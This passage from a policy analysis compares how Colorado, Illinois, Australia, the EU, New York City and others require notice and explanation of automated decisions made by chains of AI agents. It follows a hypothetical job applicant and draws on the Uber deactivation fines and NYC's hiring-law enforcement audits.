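In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' impact. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, industry objected strongly and the AI company x.AI sued to stop the act. Governor Jared Polis, who had called the act's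 compliance regime complex when he signed it, signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the risk management and impact assessment requirements and relies mainly on notices, explanations and a right to ask for review.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. A deployer must give notice when it uses technology to "materially influence" one of these decisions. To count, the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or classifying people. The duty applies even when a human makes the final choice, so an employer can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

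Lawyers disagree about whether this test is stricter than the old one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new law may lower the threshold for regulation, while another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, says the threshold is higher than the 2024 act's "substantial factor". Each has a point. The 2024 act covered an output that assisted in a decision and was capable of altering it. The new law covers almost any nontrivial factor, but only if it affects the outcome. An employer can't know beforehand which applicants an agent's output will affect, so a cautious employer will notify every applicant.

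The exclusions cover much of the work that institutions give agents. The law leaves out routine scheduling, workflow management, the communication of decisions, "clerical" uses, and narrow data-processing tasks that neither infer anything about a person nor materially influence the decision. A system that only summarises information for a human reviewer, without producing a score or recommendation that influences the result, is also exempt. An insurer's agent that condenses a long claim file would therefore normally fall outside the law, even if the adjuster reads only the summary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms generally count as compliant with the law anyway.

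These exclusions depend on the kind of work an agent does, so copying dates is clerical work no matter how a wrong date affects the applicant. Joan's lawyer could argue that the wrong date affected the outcome and so "materially influenced" it. The firm would answer that the law excludes clerical uses from the definition of material influence, and would probably win.

There is also an exception for fraud prevention, which might cover the agent that checked Joan's claims. The clause lists identity verification, monitoring and reporting controls, and ends with the words "required under state or federal law". It isn't clear whether those words limit the whole exception or only the last item. If they limit the whole exception, the firm couldn't rely on it, because no law requires a haulage firm to check a depot planner's CV for invented jobs.

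Colorado will require notice at two points. Before using the technology, a deployer can meet the requirement by posting a prominent public notice, such as a link close to the application form. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also provide a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. A lender can instead use the notice it already sends under federal law when it refuses credit, if that notice contains the same information.

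Under the law, a company that designs or markets a component for one of these systems counts as a developer, unless someone builds the component in without the company's actual knowledge. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations. If supplier A marketed its CV reader as a source of data for rankings, the firm might learn that the reader mishandles dates, but Joan would still not learn that the reader existed.

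Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that individuals cannot sue under it, and that he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed. The firm also warned that x.AI's court case might delay the law's start.

### Broad duties in Australia and Illinois

From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principle 1.7 will apply where an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision. The ranking agent would meet the second condition even if a recruiter made the final choice. The authenticity score probably would too, because it feeds directly into the ranking. An agent that copies dates has a weaker connection to the decision, and one that writes the rejection email acts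 only afterwards.

But Australians won't get a message when a program affects them. An organisation must update its privacy policy to list the kinds of personal information that the programs use, the kinds of decision they make alone and the kinds they help with. Joan could read the whole policy and learn that the firm uses software to choose whom to interview, but she wouldn't learn how many programs there were or that one of them had marked her CV as doubtful. This seems like too little information, although a union or journalist could compare many employers' policies without waiting for an applicant to complain.

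Illinois has a simpler rule, which applies only to employment. Since 1 January 2026, an employer there commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or similar decisions without giving notice. The statute sets no minimum for how much the AI must contribute. Even a tool that only reads CVs could require notice if it fits the broad definition of AI and the employer uses it for recruitment.

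The drafting leaves a gap because the duty covers recruitment but only requires employers to notify "an employee", and most applicants aren't employees. The legislature left the state's Department of Human Rights to make rules on when and how employers must give notice. A single sentence in a job advertisement could be true of all five of Joan's agents without giving her any information about the individual agents.

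### Two kinds of notice under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires one notice for people who talk to an AI system and another for people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Joan barely talked to an AI system, but the second description fits her well.

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This applies to an agent that interviews applicants or answers a customer's emails, whether or not it decides anything. The duty began on 2 August 2026 and wasn't delayed along with the rules for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cobalt points out. The European Commission has published guidelines on the duty.

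Joan isn't expected to reply to her rejection email, so it's debatable whether it counts as an interaction. If it does, she should learn that software wrote to her, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her that software also rejected her. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that other software can detect it, but a hidden mark in an email helps Joan only if her email program shows it to her. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), certain providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

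Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as a high-risk use, so deployers must tell candidates about it even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The Act separately requires human oversight and logs for high-risk systems.

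Regulation 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the duties would have begun for recruitment. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

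Even in 2027, the notice may not cover every agent in a chain. The Act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. Its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what the CV reader does. The exemption doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, so it wouldn't cover the claims check or the ranking.

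The answer therefore depends largely on what counts as one system. If supplier A sold the reader separately, it could probably rely on the exemption. If it sold a single recruitment system that included the reader, the whole system might be high-risk. Even then, Joan would be told only that the firm had used the system on her application, not what each part had done.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

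The rest of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, isn't law yet. Article 22 of the GDPR now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. The Commission's rewrite would instead say that an organisation "may" make such decisions in those three situations. Its contract exception, which EDRi calls circular, would be looser and apply even where a human could have made the decision.

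The Council of the EU first rejected this change and then brought part of it back. The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reports that the country chairing the Council's talks had deleted the rewrite from this draft, and recommends rejecting any attempt to reopen it. By April, several governments wanted a text on Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the next draft, describes a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but used the preamble to ease the contract exception.

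The Council of the EU's May draft takes the same approach. Under it, an organisation choosing among equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The comparison is therefore between automated methods, whereas under present law an equally effective human alternative can count against automation.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after that. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, which the Council left unchanged, but doesn't mention Article 22. The May draft is therefore the best guide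 to the Council's view, and the existing Article 22 still applies.

Loosening the contract exception would make more automated decisions lawful, but organisations would still have to disclose them. The Commission also proposed to excuse organisations from giving some privacy information to people who can be assumed to have it already. That exemption wouldn't apply to organisations that make automated decisions covered by Article 22, and the Council's May preamble excludes employment from it altogether.

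A change to the rules on access requests might do more to keep people uninformed. The Commission wanted organisations to be able to refuse a request from someone who uses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council narrowed this to cases where the organisation can demonstrate an "abusive intention". But its May preamble includes among the examples a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer might try to use that example to refuse a request from a rejected applicant who is collecting evidence for a discrimination claim. EDRi wants the law to state that people need not justify their requests, and that a request isn't abusive just because it is broad or exploratory.

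*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports an attempt to estimate the effect of the proposed amendments. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, for the European Trade Union Institute, applied them to four past workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated their work. The researchers concluded that workers would find it harder to get such information because employers would have broader grounds for refusing. This is a thought experiment by an institute with a side in the argument, and the Council's narrower wording should leave employers fewer grounds. But the Uber drivers already suspected that algorithms were managing them, while Joan would have to make a request without any such suspicion.

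### What Joan would hear about each agent

The table below assumes that each law was already in force and applied to both Joan and the firm. "Yes" means that a notice would cover the agent's work, though it might not name the agent.

| Agent | GDPR | AI Act, Article 26 | UK | California | Colorado | Australia | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the CV | No | Probably not | No | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
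| Checking claims | Perhaps, in an explanation of the ranking | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduling | No, except as part of the same decision | Probably not | No | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Writing the rejection | No | No | No | No | No | No | Possibly |

Joan would hear about the ranking everywhere, but only because nobody at the firm looked at her application. Suppose the recruiter had instead spent ten seconds on each of the 212 applicants, about 35 minutes in total, with the power to move anyone up. If a regulator accepted that as meaningful involvement, the firm would no longer have to give Joan the special notices under the GDPR, UK law and California's rules. Ten seconds is probably too little, but five minutes with each CV might be enough. Joan would still get a notice in Colorado and under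 Article 26 of the AI Act, and the Australian privacy policy would still mention the software.

No notice would be certain to mention the agent that misread the date, and only the vague Illinois notice might cover it. Colorado would still give Joan the best chance of finding the error. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the firm would have to explain the ranking's role and tell her how to request her personal data and correct mistakes in it. To find the error, she would have to open that message, follow the instructions and read through the fields until she reached a part-time job whose listed end date was four years too early.

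## Are people told in practice?

People are seldom told, as far as anyone has been able to check. Most requirements to disclose automated decisions are too new to have a track record. The main exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which has required employers to tell job applicants about certain hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers have searched for the notices, and state auditors have examined the city department that enforces the law.

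### What New York City requires

New York City's AI hiring law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by race and sex. It must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

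The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process. The employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it, so most applicants can be sure of avoiding the tool only if they don't apply.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the total penalty for a breach is unclear. Applicants can't sue under the law and have to rely on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to enforce it.

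Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two firms could therefore buy the same ranking software and have different duties. The law would apply to a firm that bases 40% of its decision on the ranking and 30% each on an interview and a written test, but not to one that weights all three equally, and applicants can't see the weights at either firm.

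If Joan Pereira's haulage firm were in New York, the law would almost certainly cover the agent that ranked her, because the firm closed 192 applications based on the ranking alone. It probably wouldn't cover the agent that misread her CV, because that agent produced no score or ranking.

### Searching for the notices

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search for notices and audit reports as a job seeker would. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list consisting mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers then removed the false positives.

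The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

Even the documents that existed were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. Some employers had put these documents in the website's footer and others in a careers FAQ, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students took for audit reports really were audit reports. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. Only three of the notices mentioned what types of data the tool used.

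The study probably missed some notices. The law lets employers send them by email or post, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs. But people who want to know about a tool before deciding whether to apply can see only what the students could, and they usually have less patience for searching.

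### Why a missing notice proves nothing

The researchers explicitly refuse to conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law required any.

They list seven possible explanations for an empty search. The employer may not use such a tool, may have sent its notice by email, or may have posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have an audit and be keeping it private. An applicant can't tell from the website which of these employers are obeying the law and which are breaking it.

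The magazine and campaign group Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right. Another employer used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed that employer's practice without leading to any notice.

Some evidence also suggests that companies stay silent deliberately. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. This can make financial sense. The researchers put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation that continues every day, while a published audit that showed bias could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

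Public audits remained rare after the first few months. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies in a search that ended in November 2024. That figure has the same weakness, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them should have published an audit.

### What the state's auditors found

A government auditor can examine things that a student can't, including the enforcement agency's own files. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, tested its complaints system and repeated one of its compliance checks, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

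Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. A city spokesperson had earlier told Columbia News Service that there had been none, according to *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

The auditors posed as applicants and called 311, the city's general hotline, to see what happened to people who tried to complain. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says there were only 12 calls, of which three reached the department and eight went to the state's labour department. The hotline told the remaining caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. City staff didn't log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so the department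 couldn't have learned from its own records that callers were being misdirected.

The auditors also rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same documents. They called these potential because they had not investigated each case in full. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the people who carried them out, and whether the employer had posted them properly. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

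All 32 companies the city checked came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled from the work of researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The sample therefore couldn't have included an employer that used a ranking tool but published no audit.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt note that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations without them. Those two steps would have done the most to reach employers that publish nothing.

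### Why so few people complain

To complain about an undisclosed tool, an applicant has to take several unlikely steps: find out about the tool, realise that the employer should have announced it, decide that complaining is worth the trouble, and reach the right office.

Suppose that employers in a city use such tools to reject 10,000 people in a year without telling them. If one in 50 finds out anyway, 200 people could complain. If one in 20 of those calls the hotline, the city gets ten calls, and at the rate in the Comptroller's test, two or three of them reach the department. The first two rates are invented, but under these assumptions, telling people would help more than fixing the hotline. A perfect hotline would deliver all ten calls. If the employers had told everyone and one in 20 still called, there would have been 500 calls, and the faulty hotline would have delivered 125 of them.

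The city would therefore expect as few as two complaints in two years whether nearly every employer obeyed the law or nearly every employer ignored it. The department truthfully said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its method of collecting evidence was very unlikely to produce any.

Relying on complaints also directs attention to the wrong employers, because campaigners and rivals can report a flawed audit that an employer posts but have nothing to report if it posts none. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that job seekers are "none the wiser", because they get a rejection or hear nothing and don't know why.

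### Would better enforcement fix this?

New York City will soon test how much a more active regulator can do. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection at the start of 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given it a bigger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more complex investigations and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools now. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

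The city is also considering new rules. In October, the department proposed requiring businesses to disclose automated customer service systems and let customers talk to a person instead, according to Sundaram (2026), *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own online complaints portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. The portal should help people who would otherwise have trouble navigating the hotline, but only if they know they have something to report. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

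None of these measures changes the test that lets employers decide whether Local Law 144 applies to them, but a determined regulator could check their decisions. *Null Compliance* relied on students who could only look at websites, whereas the department has promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. An inspector who spent a morning with the haulage firm's recruiter would notice that nobody opens the application of the applicant ranked 58th.

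*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could do so but rarely had. The auditors' view seems more persuasive, since the department had already reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative.

However, inspections can only uncover breaches. An employer that really does give the ranking the same weight as an interview owes its applicants no notice, and a larger inspection budget won't change that. Broader duties can be hard to enforce for a different reason. Illinois's duty has no such threshold, but the state has yet to settle what a notice must contain. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that the state published detailed draft rules and then postponed them in June. Until the required contents are defined, a regulator will struggle to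 punish vague notices.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint action, an inspection that doesn't depend on complaints. In these yearly exercises, participating national privacy authorities examine the same topic in their own countries and then pool their findings. They can send employers questionnaires or open formal investigations, and can use their ordinary powers to demand records.

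This could help Joan with the ranking. If an authority asked the haulage firm how it chose 20 of the 212 people, the firm would have to admit that no human had considered the other 192. The authority could then order the firm to give the notice that the GDPR requires for solely automated decisions. It would also have reason to look at other employers that use supplier B's ranking agent, including those whose applicants have never complained.

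The authority would find it much harder to detect the agent that misread her CV, because the GDPR requires no special notice about it, so no notice would be missing. The AI Act won't require notices to applicants until December 2027, when the joint action's year is almost over. The authority would also depend on the firm's own account of its software. Nobody at the firm has a full list of the agents, so its answers to a questionnaire could be incomplete even if everyone answered honestly.

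### Public registers

An authority would know better where to look if institutions had to publish a list of the systems they use. Several governments ask their own departments to do this, but not private employers such as Joan's haulage firm. A benefits claimant can learn from such a list that an agency uses a certain system, but not whether that system handled their own claim.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing a tool, including what it does and how staff use it. Central government departments must publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. The Dutch algorithm register collects descriptions from many levels of government, including ministries and municipalities. Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support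 administrative decisions, and to publish the result. This is more demanding than a register entry because the assessment also determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Canada also has a separate register of federal AI systems.

Compulsory registers of government AI use are rare. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Of the 36 countries surveyed, 35 used AI in government, but only three had a mandatory register of uses. Another ten had a register, but agencies could choose whether to contribute.

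Das and Guha also compared 8,368 records from registers and international databases covering 72 countries, including the UK, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States. They sorted the registers' questions into 23 types. Most registers include questions about what a system does and who is responsible for it, but few include questions about how to appeal, what the risks are or whether an outsider has evaluated it. A claimant who found the right entry would therefore often not learn how to object.

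No government has a reliable count of the systems in use, so no register can be checked against one. The next best check is to compare two lists of the same government's systems. Where Das and Guha had both a national register and an international database covering a country, the two lists overlapped only partly. Some of the difference comes from different rules about what to include, but neither list can be treated as complete.

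The United States publishes the largest body of evidence on how a register changes over time. Federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year, and the combined inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. It isn't clear how much of this growth came from new systems rather than better reporting. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier reviews. One found that about half or more of the agencies had failed to publish a required inventory. The other, by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that 15 of 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate.

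Das and colleagues tried to follow individual systems from one year to the next. This was hard because the 2024 file had no identification numbers, 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked them too, and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers matched entries by title and description, checked the less certain pairs by hand, and linked 1,332 entries across the 2024 and 2025 files.

They found that an agency can make a system less visible without removing it. In 2024, agencies labelled 272 of the linked uses as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, 44 of these were no longer in the equivalent category, now called "high-impact", so the agencies didn't have to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Most of the 44 entries gave no reason for the change or used a stock sentence. Some of the new labels may be correct, but someone reading only the 2025 inventory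 wouldn't know that the labels had changed.

How much the public learns also depends heavily on which agency is reporting. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same systems in both years. One agency supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of the answers that had disappeared.

New York City's list of its own algorithmic tools has a similar weakness. The city reported a record number in March 2026, but state auditors criticised it for relying on agencies to report what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies can't report AI agents they don't know they have, and most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had recently discovered at least one such agent.

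Public registers can include agents, since an agency can describe one in an ordinary entry, but it is much harder to tell which entries describe agents. Das and Guha compared 23 types of information, including the technology and the role of humans, but none is specifically for whether a system can change records by itself or which other systems receive its results. Five linked agents could appear as five entries, or as one entry called "application processing".

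Agents inside ordinary office software are the least likely to get their own entry. For 2025, the US government moved some common uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI into a separate file, in which each agency records only whether it uses such products for a given task. This saves agencies from describing the same writing assistant hundreds of times. But if an agency switched on a document-reading agent in software it already owned and reported it in that file, the public would see only that the agency uses commercial AI for the task. If the agent copied a claimant's dates wrongly, the claimant would find no description of the agent in the file and no way to appeal.

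## Can people who find out get a decision changed?

People who find out can often get a decision changed, but few try. Disputes about the software itself can last most of a decade, and the longest-running is Uber's with its French drivers. Unlike Joan Pereira, the drivers knew at once that something had gone wrong, because the app stopped offering them work.

### Eight years to a fine

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' driving and customer ratings, and suspended accounts it flagged for possible fraud. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the signs of fraud included taking needless detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. The software may have followed quite simple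 rules, and nothing published suggests that it was an AI agent. But like an agent, it acted automatically instead of referring cases to staff.

A group of 171 Uber drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to France's privacy regulator, the CNIL. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data from Uber, dates it to 2019 in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the case passed to the Dutch data protection authority.

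In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and for not telling drivers enough about them (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

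Uber has appealed. It says the authority examined policies that Uber "discontinued years ago", and that drivers now get human reviews and a chance to appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Sterling reports that Uber also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says its suspensions for suspected fraud are usually brief. Uber considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that number covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published a total of its own.

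In a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found that Uber's human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. That case involved different drivers, so it doesn't settle the dispute over permanent deactivations, but it suggests that Uber will need to show what its reviewers actually did.

A driver whom the software suspended in 2018 waited eight years for the fine, including about six after the complaint reached the CNIL. Even a driver suspended in 2022 waited about four years, and the appeal will add more time. Uber is still contesting two earlier fines from the same complaint, €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024. Companies often challenge such fines. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry, courts have annulled, or companies are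 challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

### What the drivers received

The €825 million fine goes to the Dutch state, so it doesn't compensate the drivers for lost income, and it doesn't restore anyone's account. Uber has stopped the practice, which helps today's drivers, but it says it did so years before the fine.

The drivers would need another case to get compensation. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Sterling in August that the group was preparing a class action for them. A European class action began in September, but it is about how Uber's algorithm sets pay, according to Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. A British drivers' group is planning a third case, about pay, data and algorithmic management, and is still inviting drivers to register their interest,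 according to TaxiPoint's *Uber’s €825m ‘robo-firing’ fine signals next gig economy battle, DRA warns*.

Two drivers who went to court themselves, one from the UK and one from Portugal, got further. Both said Uber's software had dismissed them. In April 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain the decisions and rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold relevant information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber didn't comply. Six months later, a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, the drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The money was for the drivers, but it penalized Uber for withholding an explanation and didn't compensate them for losing their work.

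The smaller of the earlier fines was also about explanations. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Dutch authority found that Uber had given drivers its guidance notes only in English and had answered their data requests in a form that was hard to use. A French driver who wanted to know why the app had locked him out therefore had to work through awkward files using notes in a foreign language. This is why PersonalData.IO's help mattered, and most people who lose a job or a loan have no such group to help them.

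An appeals process required by law may also be unavailable in practice. California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, requires Uber to let deactivated drivers appeal. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that the company ignores this requirement and that drivers lose their accounts without learning why (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*). Uber maintains that its drivers can appeal.

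### What an explanation must contain

The EU's leading case on explanations of automated decisions began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month. It refused after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her credit standing as too weak. Yet her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court that had to enforce that ruling was unsure what the agency had to do to comply, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

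In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (the Court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher.

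Credit agencies often refuse to explain their scores, saying the method is a trade secret. Under the judgment, an agency that relies on this argument must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This helps applicants, but they may have to go through a second dispute before they learn anything useful.

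In April 2026, the Dutch authority published draft guidance on how to give these explanations. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds. An organisation should always offer a general explanation, usually before it decides, covering the types of data it may use and how much each factor counts overall. It owes a specific explanation only to someone who asks, and this must include the personal data used as factors in that person's case, the weight of each, any intermediate scores or categories, and how the data led to the outcome.

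The organisation normally has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). An applicant could therefore wait three months to learn why she didn't get an interview, and by then someone else would probably have the job. The draft tells organisations to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found too unclear. The authority planned to publish a final version later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

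The explanation rights in the judgment and the draft apply to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in a significant decision, even if a human made the final choice. For recruitment, this right depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027.

### Can an explanation reveal a mistake?

An explanation helped a man in Finland see why a lender's system had automatically rejected him for a loan. He asked for the explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. He didn't need technical knowledge to see the problem, because neither his sex nor his first language should plainly have counted against him. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority uses this case to show what explanations can achieve.

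The Dutch draft is much less optimistic about complex systems. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a given result. The draft cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique yet explains a decision fully enough for the person to check it. The authority thinks no technique is good enough for the most opaque models, and it tells organisations to work out, before they use a system, whether they can explain it. Like Passi and Singh, it warns against asking a language model to explain itself.

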